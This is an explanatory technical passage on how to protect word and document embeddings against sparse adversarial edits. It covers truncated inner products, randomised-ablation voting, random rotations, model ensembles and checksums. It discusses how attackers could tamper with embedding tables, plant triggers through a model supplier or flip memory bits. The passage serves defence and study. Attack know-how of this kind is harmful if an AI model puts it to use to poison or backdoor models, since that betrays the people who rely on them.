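A truncated inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, drops the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. Here is an invented example with ten coordinates and k = 1.

| Change | Products, largest to smallest | Dot product | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 | 7 | 6 |
| A product of 2 becomes −1,000 | 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −1,000 | −995 | 2 |
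| The product of −2 becomes 1,000 | 1,000, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1 | 1,009 | 10 |

With a single edit, an attacker can change the ordinary dot product by any amount but can't move the truncated score below 2 or above 10. If two edits changed both products of 2 to −1,000, however, the truncation would remove only one of them and the score would fall to −1,000. The designer therefore needs a k at least as large as the number of edits they expect.

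Delgosha and colleagues (2021) proved a limit on the damage. If x is the original vector, x′ is a version with at most k edits, and w is the vector the system compares it with, then

|⟨w, x′⟩ₖ − ⟨w, x⟩| ≤ 8k · maxᵢ |wᵢxᵢ|.

After the attack, the truncated score differs from the clean dot product by at most 8k times the largest clean coordinate product. In the ten-coordinate example, this limit is 24, while the worst possible change is 5.

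In the 300-coordinate example, every clean product is 1/300 in size, so the limit for k = 10 is 80/300, or 0.27. The old word u starts with a score of 1 and the target t with 0. After ten edits of any size, u still scores at least 0.73 and t at most 0.27. The lemma guarantees that u stays ahead of t for up to 18 edits.

The factor of 8 is larger than necessary. Lowering a product never raises the truncated score, so the attacker does the most damage by making k products hugely negative. The truncation then removes those k products and the k largest of the others, which changes the score by at most 2k times the largest clean product, or 0.07 for ten edits. With this tighter limit, u stays ahead of t for up to 74 edits, the same number as when the attacker can only flip signs. For two words with a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee covers 37 edits.

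Truncation helps less against redirection than against disruption unless k is large. With k = 10, an attacker must make huge changes to 11 coordinates instead of one to disrupt u. But making t the nearest of 100,000 words still takes changes to about 17 to 20 coordinates, because that attack already changes more than ten. Setting k to 30 would raise both counts to 31 coordinates.

The lemma is also much weaker for vectors with a rogue dimension. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate contributes about 0.86 to the average cosine between random tokens. The limit for a single edit is then about 6.9, which rules nothing out because the score can only lie between −1 and 1.

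### The square-root threshold

Delgosha and colleagues also asked how many edits the best possible classifier could withstand. They scaled their two-label bell-curve model so that the best classifier is wrong about 16 per cent of the time without an adversary.

The FilTrun classifier first removes the most informative coordinates, which are also the most vulnerable, and then computes a truncated inner product of the rest.

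If the information is spread evenly over d coordinates, each coordinate averages 1/√d under one label and −1/√d under the other, with random variation of typical size 1. As d grows, FilTrun's error approaches 16 per cent, as it would with no edits, provided the number of edits stays well below √d. If the number of edits is well above √d, no classifier can do better than random guessing.

The square root in the second result comes from how the attack works. The adversary goes through the coordinates one by one and usually leaves them unchanged. When a value favours the true label, the adversary sometimes replaces it with a random one, just often enough that both labels produce the same distribution of values. Each coordinate is only weakly related to the label, so the probability of replacing it is only about 0.8/√d. Over all d coordinates, that comes to about 0.8√d edits, or 26 for a vector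 of 1,024. The proof allows more edits, √d · log d, so that the adversary rarely runs out.

When some coordinates carry much more information than others, the error can rise gradually instead of jumping at √d. In one of the paper's examples, a budget of d^(1/4) raises the lowest possible error from 16 to 24 per cent. (The formula printed for that example lacks a square root and would give 31 per cent.)

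Delgosha and colleagues (2022) extend the √d threshold beyond bell curves to many other kinds of random variation. They assume the variation is independent across coordinates and follows the same distribution in each. Their classifier calculates how strongly each coordinate favours one label over the other, rather than multiplying it by a fixed weight, then drops the k highest and k lowest results and adds up the rest.

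These theorems are of little use for vectors of ordinary length. For 1,024 evenly informative coordinates and one edit, the 2021 formula for FilTrun's maximum error gives 107 per cent, which guarantees nothing.

The threshold also doesn't apply directly to word lookup. The square root of 300 is about 17, but truncation keeps u ahead of t for up to 74 edits because u and t differ clearly in 150 coordinates. In the Gaussian model, each coordinate gives only weak evidence of the label. A classifier that has to combine weak evidence from many coordinates is closer to the Gaussian model.

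### Truncation in neural networks

Beliaev and colleagues built truncation into image classifiers. In the first layer of a network for handwritten digits, they replaced every dot product with a truncated one that drops the ten largest and ten smallest products. They then used adversarial training, repeatedly attacking the network and adding the successful attacks to its training data. For the CIFAR photographs, they put the truncation before the first layer of a larger network, guided by intuition rather than the theory.

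The table shows accuracy when an attacker searches for damaging pixels with up to 5,000 queries per image. Both versions of each network had adversarial training.

| Images | Pixels changed | Without truncation | With truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Digits | 3 | 0% | 93.0% |
| Digits | 5 | 0% | 81.8% |
| Digits | 8 | 0% | 58.8% |
| Photographs (CIFAR) | 0 | 87.7% | 87.3% |
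| Photographs | 3 | 39.7% | 67.8% |
| Photographs | 8 | 26.4% | 53.1% |

Truncation made a large difference to accuracy under attack and barely lowered ordinary accuracy, although adversarial training itself lowered the CIFAR network's ordinary accuracy by three or four points. The accuracies under attack are probably too high, because they depend on how long the attacker searches. With eight altered pixels, the digit network's accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent after 300 queries to 73.2 per cent after 1,000 and 58.8 per cent after 5,000, so a longer search might lower it further.

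A different attack let pixels go up to 100 times beyond their normal range. The median number of pixels needed to fool the digit network was 1 without truncation and 17 with it. Seventeen is more than the ten products that truncation drops at each end, possibly because the edited pixels produce both large positive and large negative products, so truncation can remove up to 20 of them.

Truncation also replaces the filter in this design. Choosing which coordinates to filter takes a lot of computation, but training can get the same effect by setting those coordinates' weights to zero (Delgosha et al., 2024). Delgosha and colleagues also prove that adversarial training finds a nearly optimal truncated linear classifier if there is enough data. The amount of data required in the proof grows roughly with the number of coordinates times the number of edits.

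Nobody seems to have tried truncation in a language model. Each token's vector enters the first layer through dot products with rows of weights. Developers could truncate those dot products, but they would have to train the model with the truncation in place. In a vector database, truncation would mean that the score is no longer an ordinary dot product, which many fast search methods require.

### Voting over random subsets

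*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes randomised ablation, a method that keeps a small random set of coordinates, blanks out the rest and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a few coordinates, most of the random sets contain none of them, so the classifier gives the same answers on those sets as it did before the attack.

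This leads to a guarantee. If each set keeps s of d coordinates and the attacker changes r of them, the chance that a set contains at least one altered coordinate is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, s) / C(d, s),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from d. No answer's share of the votes can change by more than Δ. If the leading answer has more than 50 per cent plus Δ before the attack, it is certain to win afterwards. The system estimates the shares from a sample, so in practice the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

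On MNIST, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of 784 pixels. The classifier was about 97 per cent accurate, and for the median image they certified that changing any eight pixels would not alter the answer. At eight pixels Δ is 0.38, so the winning digit needed about 88 per cent of the vote. Keeping five pixels reduced accuracy to about 32 per cent.

The certificate covers edits of any size, since a set that leaves out the edited pixel gives the same vote whatever the pixel contains. Beliaev and colleagues list randomised ablation among the defences that fail when pixel values can be 100 times larger than normal, but they say they couldn't run that test, and their claim contradicts the proof. Larger values might lower the number of edited pixels the method withstood in Levine and Feizi's tests with actual attacks, which was 31, but not the eight it guarantees.

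The number of edits the certificate can cover for an embedding depends on how few coordinates the system can work with. These are the limits for a vector of 1,024 coordinates, assuming the votes are unanimous before the attack.

| Coordinates kept | Most edits the certificate can cover |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0 |
| 256 | 2 |
| 64 | 10 |
| 16 | 43 |

An encoder that works well with a random half of its coordinates therefore has no guarantee against even one edit, because half of the random sets would contain the edited coordinate. To cover ten edits, the encoder has to give nearly the same answer from 64 coordinates. This may be realistic for classification, where Kisako and colleagues found that 64 of 4,096 coordinates were almost enough, but the same cut reduced retrieval quality by nearly a third.

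In the 300-coordinate example, random sets of 30 coordinates are almost always enough to identify u correctly among 100,000 words, and the certificate covers changes of any size to up to six coordinates. Keeping fewer coordinates in each set raises that limit slightly, but as the sets shrink, u soon becomes hard to distinguish from words that happen to have the same signs on the coordinates kept.

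A classifier for embeddings would also need a way to represent a blank. Zero can't mark one because it is an ordinary value for a coordinate, as it is for a pixel. Levine and Feizi solved this for pixels by storing each grey value v as the pair (v, 1 − v) and each blank as (0, 0). The vote also requires thousands of passes through the network for each answer. That might be acceptable for checking a suspicious text, but hardly for every token a language model writes.

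*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses the same kind of vote to find what an attacker changed. An attacker can only alter the votes of subsets that contain an altered feature, so altered features that flip the result must strongly influence it. The paper proves that at least a certain number of the altered features will rank among the most influential ones. Applied to an embedding, the method could point a defender to the edited coordinates.

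### Rotating the vector

A rotation replaces each coordinate with a weighted sum of all of them while keeping every length and dot product the same. One rotation of four coordinates turns (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), and both vectors have length 10. A random rotation of XLNet's last layer would spread the rogue dimension's value of 180 over all 768 coordinates, adding about 6.5 to a typical one.

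Rotation helps if the attacker edits the vector afterwards, as someone with write access to a database of rotated vectors would. In XLNet's last layer, editing a typical coordinate could then raise an unrelated item's cosine with a query to only about 0.04, as after standardisation, and editing the largest of the 768 could raise it to about 0.12. With a plain dot product, though, a single edit can still raise the score without limit.

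If the attacker edits the original vector and the system rotates it afterwards, every dot product comes out exactly as it would have without the rotation. The rotation then matters only if the system does something else to the vector, and it can help or hurt. Take an edit ten times the usual size in the 300-coordinate example:

- **Max-abs scaling to three bits.** Without a rotation, the edit makes the other 299 coordinates round to zero. With one, the edit shifts each coordinate by only about 0.6 of its usual size, so most of the information survives.
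- **Sign codes.** Without a rotation, the edit changes at most one sign. With one, it changes about 55.

Like sign codes, truncation and clipping rely on a sparse edit being confined to a few coordinates, which is a problem because a rotation spreads the edit over all of them.

Keeping the rotation secret gives stored vectors some extra protection. An attacker who doesn't know a query's rotated values can't tell whether to write a large positive or negative number, so a huge edit raises the item's score only about half the time. But an attacker who can read the stored vectors and run the same encoder on the same texts can work out a 768-coordinate rotation from 768 suitable texts by solving linear equations. They could then rotate any vector and overwrite the whole record with it.

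### Combining several models

A system can also give each word several vectors from separate models and take a majority vote of the models' outputs. An edit to one embedding table changes only one vote. If three classifiers vote and controlling each takes 64 edited coordinates, as it did for BERT on SST-2, an attacker would need to edit 64 coordinates in each of two tables, or 128 in total.

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, tested such a vote against a different attack. They trained ten sentiment classifiers on word2vec embeddings of 100 to 1,100 coordinates. The attack replaced important words in a review with close synonyms until the classifier changed its answer. Each replacement swapped one word's whole vector for another's and left the embedding tables unchanged.

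The table shows the average accuracy on film reviews over the ten attacks, each built against one classifier.

| Classifier | Accuracy on attacked reviews |
|---|---|
| The one the attack targeted | 27% |
| A single classifier of another size | 77% |
| Vote of three classifiers | 78% |
| Vote of five classifiers | 77% |

The votes did far better than the targeted classifier, but no better than a single classifier that the attacker hadn't targeted. Without an attack, accuracy was between 91 and 97 per cent. The film-review figures are all whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 reviews, so small differences mean little. On tweets, the attacks were weaker and the votes again did about as well as an untargeted classifier.

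Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works only on a model with the same number of coordinates. But their experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of separate training, because they didn't train two models of the same size and test whether an attack on one fooled the other. Separate training may be the better explanation, because attacks transferred no better between models of 1,000 and 1,050 coordinates than between models whose sizes differed much more.

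They also didn't attack the vote itself. The attack needs only a model's predictions and confidence scores, so an attacker could run it directly against the combined system. A vote protects against edited embedding tables only if the attacker can't edit most of them. A supplier who provides all three models can put the same trigger in each.

### Checking stored copies

The methods so far try to get the right answer from a damaged vector. Integrity checks try to detect the damage.

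| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Any change since someone computed it | Earlier changes, and changes by someone who can also replace the checksum |
| Signed model file | Any change since signing, or a signature from the wrong publisher | Changes before signing, and changes in memory after the check |
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a small block of memory | New values that a program writes normally, and some larger groups of flips |

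A checksum is a short number computed from every byte of a file. With a cryptographic checksum, an attacker can't realistically find a different file that gives the same number. A sparse edit is therefore no more likely to pass the check than a large one, though it can be when the check measures length or angle.

A checksum for the whole file shows that something changed but not where. Storing one for each row would let the system find the damaged word and restore it from a backup. A row of 1,024 16-bit coordinates takes up 2,048 bytes and a common checksum takes up 32, so the extra storage would be under 2 per cent. The system has to keep the checksums where an attacker can't write, or compute them with a secret key. Otherwise, the attacker could edit a row and update its checksum to match.

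A publisher creates a signature from a checksum using a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Systems usually verify the signature when they load the model, so catching a later Rowhammer bit flip requires repeated checks in memory, like those Yamamoto and Matsuura used on cached vectors.

Error-correcting memory works on much smaller pieces, commonly adding 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which hold four 16-bit coordinates. This design repairs one flipped bit per piece and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. It doesn't protect against someone who edits the embedding table through software, because the memory computes new check bits for whatever value the program writes.

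Developers can build similar protection into the model file. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a three-part defence that includes storing a model's weights in an error-correcting code. Removing the code mainly weakened the defence against sparse attacks. On its own, the code protected better against ProFlip, an attack that flips selected bits, than against small changes to many weights. The model with only the code was 0.57 megabytes, while BERT's embedding table alone would need about 23 megabytes at one byte per coordinate. The result is therefore weak evidence about large models, and the tests covered weights in general rather than word vectors.

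None of these checks helps if the supplier edited a row before making the trusted copy. They will all pass, and error-correcting memory will preserve the edited row. Keeping three copies and taking the majority value also fails if all three come from the same edited file.

To catch such an edit, the defender needs a reference the attacker couldn't alter, such as BERT's original embedding table or, for a document's vector, the text and a clean encoder. If a publisher trains a new model and edits an embedding row before release, there is no earlier public version to compare it with, so the defender would have to look for signs of the edit in the model's behavior.
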